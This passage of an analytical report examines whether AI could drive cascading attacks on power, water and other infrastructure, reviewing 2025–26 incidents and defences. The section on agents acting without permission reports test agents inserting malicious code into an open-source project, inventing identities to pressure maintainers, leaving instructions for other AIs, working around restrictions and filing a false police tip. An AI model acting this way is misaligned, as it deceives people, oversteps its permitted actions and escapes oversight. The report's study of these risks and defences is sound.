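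Attacking one site is rarely enough to start a cascade. Grid companies plan for single failures under the N-1 rule, and plants fail every week without wider consequences. A compound attack would need several successes close together. If three independent attacks each succeed 30% of the time, all three succeed less than 3% of the time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time. A higher success rate at single sites therefore helps compound attacks much more than single ones, and that rate rose between the spring and December.

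It is much less clear that skill at hacking would carry over to planning a cascade. The agents on Zero Energy succeeded by trying something, seeing at once whether it had worked, and correcting themselves. A planner of cascades would get no such feedback, because nobody can rehearse on a national grid, and would have to rely on a simulation. The methods that Hines and colleagues compared often disagreed.

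The best counterargument is that AI could build much better simulations if it had the data, and a model good at breaking into companies might steal that data. Progress on the fourth premise would then also strengthen the second, though nobody knows by how much. Grid operators already have much of the data, and cascades still surprise them.

A direct test of whether a model can predict cascading failures would need a simulation of linked systems, gaps in the data like those a real attacker would face, and simulated operators who sometimes act unexpectedly. Even then, a high score would show only that the model could predict the simulation, which might differ from a real grid in important ways.

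AI could also cause widespread harm more simply, by letting an attacker hit many weakly defended sites at once. At the newer model's typical cost on Zero Energy, a hundred runs would total about $17,000. The attacker would not need failures to spread by themselves, or to know how operators would react. The result would be closer to a common-cause failure, like the freeze in Texas, than to a planned cascade. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry mainly about this kind of attack, and the test results fit their argument better than they fit the full threat model.

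## AI in real attacks on infrastructure

Attackers have used AI against real infrastructure, but the publicly known physical disruptions have been brief and local. Officials and security companies documented four main cases between December 2025 and December 2026: attacks on Polish energy sites, American water systems and a British power plant, and a wave of AI-assisted break-ins that the FBI described on 5 December 2026. AI clearly played a large part only in the break-ins. None of the public accounts describes a failure in one infrastructure causing a failure in another.

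### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to damage at least 30 wind and solar farms, two plants that produce heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, written by one of Poland's national cyber response teams, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom and wanted only to destroy. It concludes that a single group carried them out.

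The farms kept generating, but they lost contact with the local grid operators, which could no longer control them remotely. At the larger heat plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software halted the destructive program after it had started on more than 100 machines. A second attempt that day also failed. The worst disruption was at the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped briefly, but customers kept their heat and electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attacker was still in the network. They first blamed contractors working on the site, and the investigation took more than three months.

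No site failed because another had, although the attacker did reach the smaller plant from one of the wind farms through a communications network that both used. Analysts calculated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity if the attack had succeeded. That figure probably refers to the larger plant's heat customers, though losing heat in a Polish winter would also have been serious.

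This is the closest of the recent cases to a compound attack, because one group struck several energy sites on the same very cold day. But there is no sign that the group meant the effects to build on one another, and CERT Polska considers the manufacturer an opportunistic target unrelated to the rest. The attackers also changed some equipment in ways that CERT Polska thinks were intended to slow repairs. Planning to delay the defenders is much easier than getting their response to do damage, which the third premise requires.

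AI's known contribution was tiny. One function in the program used against the manufacturer had comments that made no sense, which is partly why CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written it. The attackers seem to have expected the function to work faster than a simpler method, but it was slower. The follow-up report does not mention AI. People chose the targets. Intruders had been active in the larger plant's network since March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were from the same group as the attackers. Britain and EU member states blame Russia's FSB security service, according to ABC News.

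Investigators noticed the function because it was clumsy. Well-made AI code is much harder to tell from a person's, and the attackers destroyed many of the logs. The public record may therefore understate how much AI helps attackers, in this attack and others.

### American water systems

In late July 2026, attackers locked American water utilities out of their controllers, the small industrial computers that monitor and run equipment such as pumps. The attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July and affected utilities in at least 12 states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA knew of no significant disruption.

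Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency, 2026). One Georgia utility told customers to boil their water and restored service within a few hours. Two in New Jersey switched to manual operation without interrupting supplies. CISA (2026) said that other utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period, but did not say how long.

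The official notices describe harm to water services only. The FBI and EPA found that outside contractors had set up similar systems for several of the victims. An attack that worked on one of a contractor's customers might therefore work on others. If many utilities failed for that reason, it would be a common-cause failure.

Authorities suspect Iran-linked groups, which had increased their attacks on American water and energy systems after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February. Minnesota officials were not sure that a single group was responsible. One group that claimed the Minnesota attacks also claimed access to power grids and telecommunications, but hackers have reason to exaggerate. Ryan Whelan, head of cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, told Cybersecurity Dive that part of the aim was "just a fear factor." Attackers can largely achieve that aim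 without causing a cascade.

The FBI and EPA notice and the CISA alert, both issued on 30 July, do not mention AI. A joint advisory issued on 19 August by the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA (2026) was the first official warning to link AI with attacks on such controllers in this campaign. The agencies said that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at one manufacturer's controllers. They described the threat as active, not theoretical, and said that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to develop working tools of this kind.

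The advisory does not connect the device to the water attacks or say who the attackers were. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the device had played a key role in the water attacks, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers. Iran-linked hackers had by then expanded to several manufacturers, so a connection is plausible.

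The advisory also reports no disruption. The agencies believed that the attackers were studying equipment and testing their tools in order to disrupt it later, and the advisory lists cascading effects only as a possible consequence. The attackers looked for equipment that was exposed to the internet or poorly protected, across manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. This method finds the targets that are easiest to reach, but an attacker planning a cascade would need to find the components on which the rest of the system depends. Some easily reached targets are also components of this kind, but the attacker would need to know which ones.

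Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, the company that tested AI models on attack planning, is more pessimistic. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that the activity was the first half of an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done." That seems right for stopping a pump at one poorly protected site, but it would not hold for a cascade, where the hard part is working out which failures will follow.

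### The British power plant

A small British power plant also shut down for four days in July after a cyberattack. The Telegraph first reported the attack in August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government confirmed the incident but has not formally attributed it, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

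This is the longest outage with a published duration among these cases, and it had almost no effect beyond the plant. The government described the plant as a small-scale generator and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Under the N-1 rule, grids have to cope with the loss of much larger plants, so the limited effect is to be expected.

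Much about the case is still unknown, including the type of plant and the equipment involved. It is also unclear from published accounts whether the hackers stopped the plant or its staff shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline's staff did in 2021. Articles about AI and infrastructure often cite the case, but so far nobody has published evidence that AI was involved.

### When the AI picked out the industrial system

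People chose the targets in Poland, and probably in the other two cases. An intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026 is more complicated. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts.

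The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. After breaking into the utility's IT network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude identified a server connected to the equipment that ran the water and drainage system, flagged it as an important target and looked for a way in. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no other sign that the attacker had reached the OT. The attack had no physical effects.

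An AI therefore supplied both the knowledge of industrial systems that its user lacked and the idea of targeting them. This supports the fourth premise, since one obstacle for attackers has been recognising what matters in an unfamiliar network. But recognising that a water utility's control server is important is much easier than predicting how the utility's failure would affect a city's other services.

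The case also falls between the two versions of the threat model. A person started the intrusion and set its general aim, and the AI chose one of its objectives. As attackers delegate larger tasks, it will more often be unclear whether a human or an AI "selected the target."

### The FBI notice and the British forecast

By December, attackers were delegating far more of their work to AI. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that since at least October hackers had used AI to automate several phases of an intrusion, from first exploring a network to taking data out of it. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, not a system more capable than any human. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces the term to an executive order by the Trump administration.

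The notice refers to campaigns across "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement." American officials count government services as infrastructure, so the phrase covers more than power stations and waterworks. The notice describes break-ins and data theft, but no stopped plant or interrupted service. It does not name the victims or the attackers, or explain how the attackers chose their targets. Skinner adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

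This is the strongest evidence so far that attackers can hand much of an intrusion to AI in practice as well as in tests. But it concerns IT systems, and stolen data matters for the threat model mainly if it helps someone plan a later attack. The notice contains no evidence that anyone has used the data that way.

A month earlier, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had said that the United Kingdom would probably face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. In its annual report, published at the same time, the centre judged that AI was more likely to improve and scale up existing tactics than to find entirely new vulnerabilities. The ABC News article includes both statements, which are compatible. Horne's forecast is much weaker than the threat model, because a single AI-assisted attack on one utility would fulfil it. The Mexican intrusion, though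 unsuccessful, was already an attack of that kind.

The second judgement may be too cautious. A week before Horne spoke, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to discover in a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. A new flaw gives attackers another way to break in, but finding one doesn't show how a failure would spread afterwards. Scale matters more for cascading failures. Horne warned that AI would let attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable," which would make simultaneous attacks on many separate sites more likely.

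### Ordinary weaknesses and worst cases

Some specialists think that talk of an AI-driven collapse distracts from weaknesses that already cause harm. Dragos comes close to this position, having published the Mexican case partly to counter "fear and hype" about autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure, a capability it had not seen in real attacks on industrial systems. In its account, AI made industrial systems more visible to intruders, but the intrusion still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace similarly told Sabin that AI gives attackers speed and reach, while old problems remain, including equipment that is hard to update or cannot simply be switched off.

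Cyberattacks already cause plenty of harm. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in refrigeration systems at French supermarkets, thawing food. Horne said that this was not an AI attack and that the equipment was old, connected directly to the internet and still using default passwords. A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $260 million in direct losses and also hurt its suppliers. The National Cyber Security Centre estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year.

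As advice on what to fix first, the argument is hard to fault. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the threat model, because the weaknesses that cause small disruptions today are also where a more ambitious attacker would start. Dragos's observation is ageing as well. It concerned models from the winter of 2025–26, and Booz Allen's tests that autumn showed newer ones handling unfamiliar industrial equipment. Its point about real attacks has held up better, since the later official warnings still describe no autonomous AI attack that disrupted physical equipment. (Dragos sells industrial security, so it has little commercial reason to play down the danger.)

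### AI agents that attacked without permission

In the other version of the threat model, an AI attacks without anyone directing it to. The nearest real events happened during safety tests. In AISI's July 2026 incident, two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented online identities to press the project's volunteers to accept it. Agents also left messages for one another in public places, and instructions they expected other companies' AI systems to read and carry out.

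AISI was not aware of any real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The agents had not escaped from a closed environment. The test had open internet access and disabled safeguards, two of the conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki list for an autonomous catastrophe. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need that instruction.

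These circumstances explain much of what the agents did, but they don't excuse all of it. The agents may have mistaken the real world for part of the exercise, which would be reassuring. That seems to have happened in a separate test by the security company Irregular the next day, when OpenAI models attacked a real website after a configuration error had let them onto the internet. It is less clear whether the same mistake explains AISI's incident. An agent that invents identities to win over volunteers is acting as if it had real people to persuade, though it might do the same in what it believed was a simulation. According to Cyber Daily, AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours," to an extent and severity it had not anticipated.

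In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam.

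In both sets of incidents, the agents were trying to finish an assigned task, and they either used outsiders to do it or ignored the effect on them. Nothing published suggests that any of the agents wanted to cause widespread harm, and none attacked a power, gas, water or communications system. The incidents do make it more credible that an agent pursuing a narrow goal could cause serious damage by accident, particularly because some of Anthropic's incidents occurred during everyday internal work and not only in hacking tests. Such an accident would still not fit the threat model, which requires a plan that relies on failures spreading and on defenders reacting in a particular way.

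The incidents are more direct evidence of whether people would notice an AI acting on its own. AISI's agents used deception and cooperated with one another, and AISI's security team found out through unusual data transfers. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable." The Claude model made no known effort to hide, so an agent preparing an attack over several weeks might have had time to do so.

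## What could stop such an attack or limit its harm

The threat model depends on all five premises, so a defence can work by weakening any one of them. Most of the available defences are old, and engineers designed them for storms, accidents and ordinary hackers. Some weaken one premise but strengthen another. For example, splitting a grid into separate parts limits how far a failure can spread, but it also cuts off neighbouring parts that could have sent power.

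### Stopping failures from spreading

Backup power is the simplest way to keep a blackout from spreading to other systems. Korkali and colleagues give the example of batteries for traffic signals on important roads. In percolation models, when enough nodes have their own supply, the network collapses gradually instead of abruptly.

In *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011) simulated two random networks, in which 90% of the nodes depended on the other network, to examine which nodes should be independent. When they chose the independent 10% at random, the networks fell apart once about 45% of the nodes in one of them had failed. When they chose the best-connected nodes instead, the networks held until about 65% had failed, not far short of the 75% that a single network can lose. To make the collapse gradual, about 40% of the nodes had to be independent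 if chosen at random, but only about 10% if chosen well.

The researchers also tested their method on a model of Italy's grid and communication network. Making four of the 39 communication servers independent substantially reduced the damage from losing 14 servers at random. The 2003 blackout did not spread through communications, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that the change would make similar failures less likely. Their general finding is more useful, because it means that a few well-placed backups can limit damage as much as many scattered ones. Finding the right places requires a map of dependencies between companies, which few regions have.

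Backups can also fail together with the supply they replace, as they did in the 2004 flood in Rome. An intruder could also cause both to fail, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises that nobody should be able to control backup generators from a less critical network.

Removing a dependency altogether is more reliable where possible, as with the Texas pipeline compressors that burn gas instead of drawing power from the grid. But cutting links does not always help. *Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures* (2022) found that networks carrying the same kind of load, such as different layers of a power grid, were generally most robust at an intermediate level of coupling. Texas had too little coupling of this kind in 2021, when it could import very little power.

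Another approach is islanding, in which part of a grid separates and runs on its own sources. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015) lists it among the ways to limit overload failures. Western New York's grid kept running on its own in 2003, but Italy's collapsed that year after it was cut off, as did the grids of Spain and Portugal in 2025.

An island survives if, when it separates, its voltage is healthy and its generation nearly matches its demand. Both conditions change from hour to hour. Planning an island in advance, with enough generation and its own controls, makes survival more likely but means paying for capacity that is often idle. Operators can also use a surviving island to restore power to neighbouring areas.

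### Plans that still work when everyone uses them

Emergency plans can interfere with one another, as when load shedding in Texas disrupted the gas supply. The state now requires joint planning and drills, which should weaken the third premise, because defenders who find a harmful interaction before an attacker does can remove it.

The Australian guide, part of the CI Fortify programme, applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks. It advises operators to prepare to isolate their most important OT, which means disconnecting it from all other networks while keeping the service running. Isolation interrupts the automatic exchange of data with other utilities and grid dispatchers, so the guide advises operators to work through the consequences with them beforehand. It also recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency.

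The guide warns that operators will compete for the same technicians, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A plan that works for one utility could therefore fail if every utility in the region carried it out on the same day, a problem that only a joint exercise is likely to reveal.

Joint planning creates a security risk because the information partners need to share would also help an attacker. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, describes network diagrams and similar engineering records as highly valuable to adversaries. It also warns that gathering operational data in one place creates a risk. Sharing such information is probably still worthwhile, since operators can't protect a dependency they don't know about, but these risks are a reason to share conclusions more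 widely than raw data.

### Running plants by hand

Staff who can run a plant by hand make almost every other defence easier. Manual operation kept the 2016 outage in Kyiv short and let two New Jersey water utilities keep supplying their customers in July 2026.

Few organisations seem able to operate manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The others may be able to keep part of their service going, but the power cuts of 2003 and 2021 lasted up to four days in places, and an operator searching its systems for an intruder might need to work manually for longer.

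The nine agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. They recommend that any process run with AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

Manual operation is a good fallback for a water pump, but it cannot replace the fast controls of a power grid. In Spain in 2025, for example, the voltage rose too fast for people to control.

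### Keeping intruders away from equipment

AI-driven hacking tools let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each, but have not yet changed attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit, according to CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). If so, the usual precautions should still work, and neglecting them has become more dangerous.

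The most basic precaution is to take control equipment off the public internet. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the equipment affected in the American water attacks should never have been online. Some devices had default passwords or none and were not separated from the rest of the utility's network. Removing such devices from the internet would particularly hamper an attacker who wanted to hit many sites at once and so needed to find easy targets quickly.

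Separating IT from OT limits what an intruder can reach after breaking in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with four other US government departments and agencies, calls this separation one of the most effective controls and recommends that each section of a network be able to run without the others. It also warns that mistakes and unauthorised connections can defeat the separation, so operators have to keep checking it. They should assume that someone will breach the IT network, since recent AI models are good at this.

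Full separation is not always possible. Pipelines and water systems cover large areas and may have to use a telephone company's lines, in which case the Australian guide recommends strong encryption. Isolated systems also miss software updates, and staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

AI can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, as PNNL's experiment with a simulated water plant suggested. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that experts expect AI to help both attackers and defenders, because industrial systems are so specialised that they used to discourage both.

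Fixing a flaw is often harder than finding it. A utility may have to stop a process to update its controllers, and some old equipment no longer receives updates. Even scanning an old device can knock it offline, according to CISA's guidance on zero trust. When operators cannot fix a flaw promptly, the guidance advises them to isolate the system and monitor it more closely. AI therefore probably helps defenders less with industrial equipment than with ordinary software, at least until operators replace the oldest devices.

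### Restricted models and safeguards

AI developers can limit who uses their most capable models. They began doing so in early 2026 because of security risks, according to Cisco's *Shields up*. Cisco, a network equipment maker, changed its own defences as a result of working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview and gaining access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

This approach gives selected defenders a head start. Its value depends on whether repairs reach vulnerable equipment before attackers get similar models. A large manufacturer can use the time to fix its products, but a small water company may take months to install the update or may never install it.

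Developers also add safeguards to the models they release. Anthropic has updated the classifiers that detect Claude's highest-risk users, after an analysis of misuse found that these users stood out for how they orchestrated the AI's work and no longer for their technical skill. A safeguard that screens only for expert-sounding requests would miss some of them.

Safeguards have failed at least once in a case involving infrastructure, when Claude helped the intruder at the Mexican water utility. It is hard to know how many other attempts they stopped, because a refused user may try another model.

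Open-weight models are the main limit on both measures, because users can remove the safeguards, no company monitors what they do, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. In Frenos's planning test, the best open-weight model did better than three frontier models. Restrictions on commercial models therefore delay attackers more than they stop them. The delay may be more useful against cascading attacks than against simple break-ins, because planning a cascade would probably require the best models available.

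### Automatic containment and human approval

The FBI's notice of 5 December 2026 argues that AI-driven attacks move much faster than human ones, so the first steps to contain them should be automatic, with systems immediately cancelling stolen login details and isolating affected computers. Staff should review the incident afterwards. The 16-minute attack in Booz Allen's laboratory supports the concern about speed, as a small utility might not have anyone awake to respond in that time.

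But the third premise is most plausible for automatic responses. An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic disconnection could trigger it deliberately, so that the defenders' own system interrupts their service. A person making the decision might notice that something was wrong, or decide that keeping the service connected was worth the risk.

Guidance for industrial systems gives people a larger role. CISA's alert on AI-driven tools tells organisations to name staff who are authorised to carry out pre-approved and tested containment steps. CISA's zero trust guidance warns that isolating operational technology too aggressively can disrupt critical processes and even cause accidents, and recommends deciding in advance when to disconnect and who may do it. For example, shutting down may be the safest choice if an intruder reaches a plant's safety network, but the operator may choose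 to keep running if the intruder has reached only a workstation that is disconnected from the plant.

The Australian guide adds stages, and its example plan for a fictional electricity company starts by blocking remote workers and ends with complete isolation. The company sets the trigger for each stage beforehand, which saves time in an emergency while still leaving the difficult decisions to people.

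The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because the FBI notice mainly concerns websites, cloud services and login details. It makes sense to automate the blocking of an employee's account, because a mistake can soon be reversed, but to have an authorised person decide whether to disconnect a pumping station, because a mistake can leave a town without water. The FBI also wants human validation before any internal AI tool that reads untrusted outside information can make payments or change records or system settings. The nine agencies go further for industrial equipment, advising operators to limit AI's active control of it without a human in the loop. They say that AI making decisions independently could increase the risk of cascading failures by linking actions more tightly.

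Automatic containment can interrupt a physical service even when it is limited to IT, if the business cannot operate without its office computers. Colonial Pipeline's intruders apparently never got beyond its IT systems, yet the company stopped the pipeline.

Requiring human approval also leaves the response predictable to an attacker who has obtained the plan and knows its triggers. A better protection is to make disconnection nearly harmless. If a water company can keep supplying its customers while disconnected, an attacker gains little by provoking the disconnection, whether a person or a program carries it out. Until a plant can do that, there is a good case for keeping a person in charge of disconnecting it, even though this will sometimes be too slow.

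### Spare equipment and practised restoration

The fifth premise depends heavily on how quickly operators can repair the damage. CI Fortify asks them to document their systems, back up important files and rehearse replacing components, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA's zero trust guidance also suggests keeping standby systems ready to swap in and licensed copies of the engineering software on site. Without that software, a utility might be unable to set up its spare controllers. Some older devices cannot be backed up, so staff may need printed records of their settings.

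Physical spares are a harder problem because manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and replacing one can take a year or more. American utilities have had a programme for sharing spare transformers since 2006. Such a pool works well when damage is local, but a compound attack that destroyed transformers in several regions could exhaust it.

Untested recovery plans often fall short. During the 2003 blackout in Italy, most attempts to keep thermal generating units running by powering only their own equipment failed. Regular rehearsals would probably find many such faults. They also prepare operators for storms and accidents, so they are among the easiest defences to justify, even to someone who doubts the threat model.

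### Small utilities and binding rules

The operators that most need these defences have the least access to them. Crichton and colleagues found that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI-related risks. They recommended more mutual assistance, in which organisations lend one another staff during emergencies and share the work of checking products. This suits small utilities, which can rarely afford a full-time specialist.

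U.S. government help has become less certain. CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and the administration proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency also planned to hire more than 300 people, so it may recover some capacity.

Most of the recent guidance, including CI Fortify, is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) argues that regulators, insurers and courts may still judge companies against CI Fortify after an incident. That gives large companies a reason to comply but does not provide small ones with the money to do so.

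Binding rules vary by industry. NERC's mandatory standards cover the main North American power grid but leave out much of the local distribution network. A 2018 law requires American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement that October after several states and water associations sued. The European Union's NIS2 directive sets security duties for energy and water companies, though it generally exempts small ones.

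In October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, urged CISA to issue a binding directive on industrial equipment, Greig reports. The directive would apply to federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings with their own power, water and access controls, but not to the town water systems whose experience the group cited as a warning. In November, the group called for better cybersecurity funding for operators with few resources and stronger security requirements for products. Some of its members sell industrial security and would benefit from both, but secure products would help a small utility without requiring it to hire anyone.

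Contractors are another way to reach small utilities, since they had set up similar systems for several victims of the water attacks. CISA has asked operators to share the CI Fortify guidance with their contractors and suppliers. A contractor that corrected its standard installation could protect many towns, including some where nobody has read the guidance.
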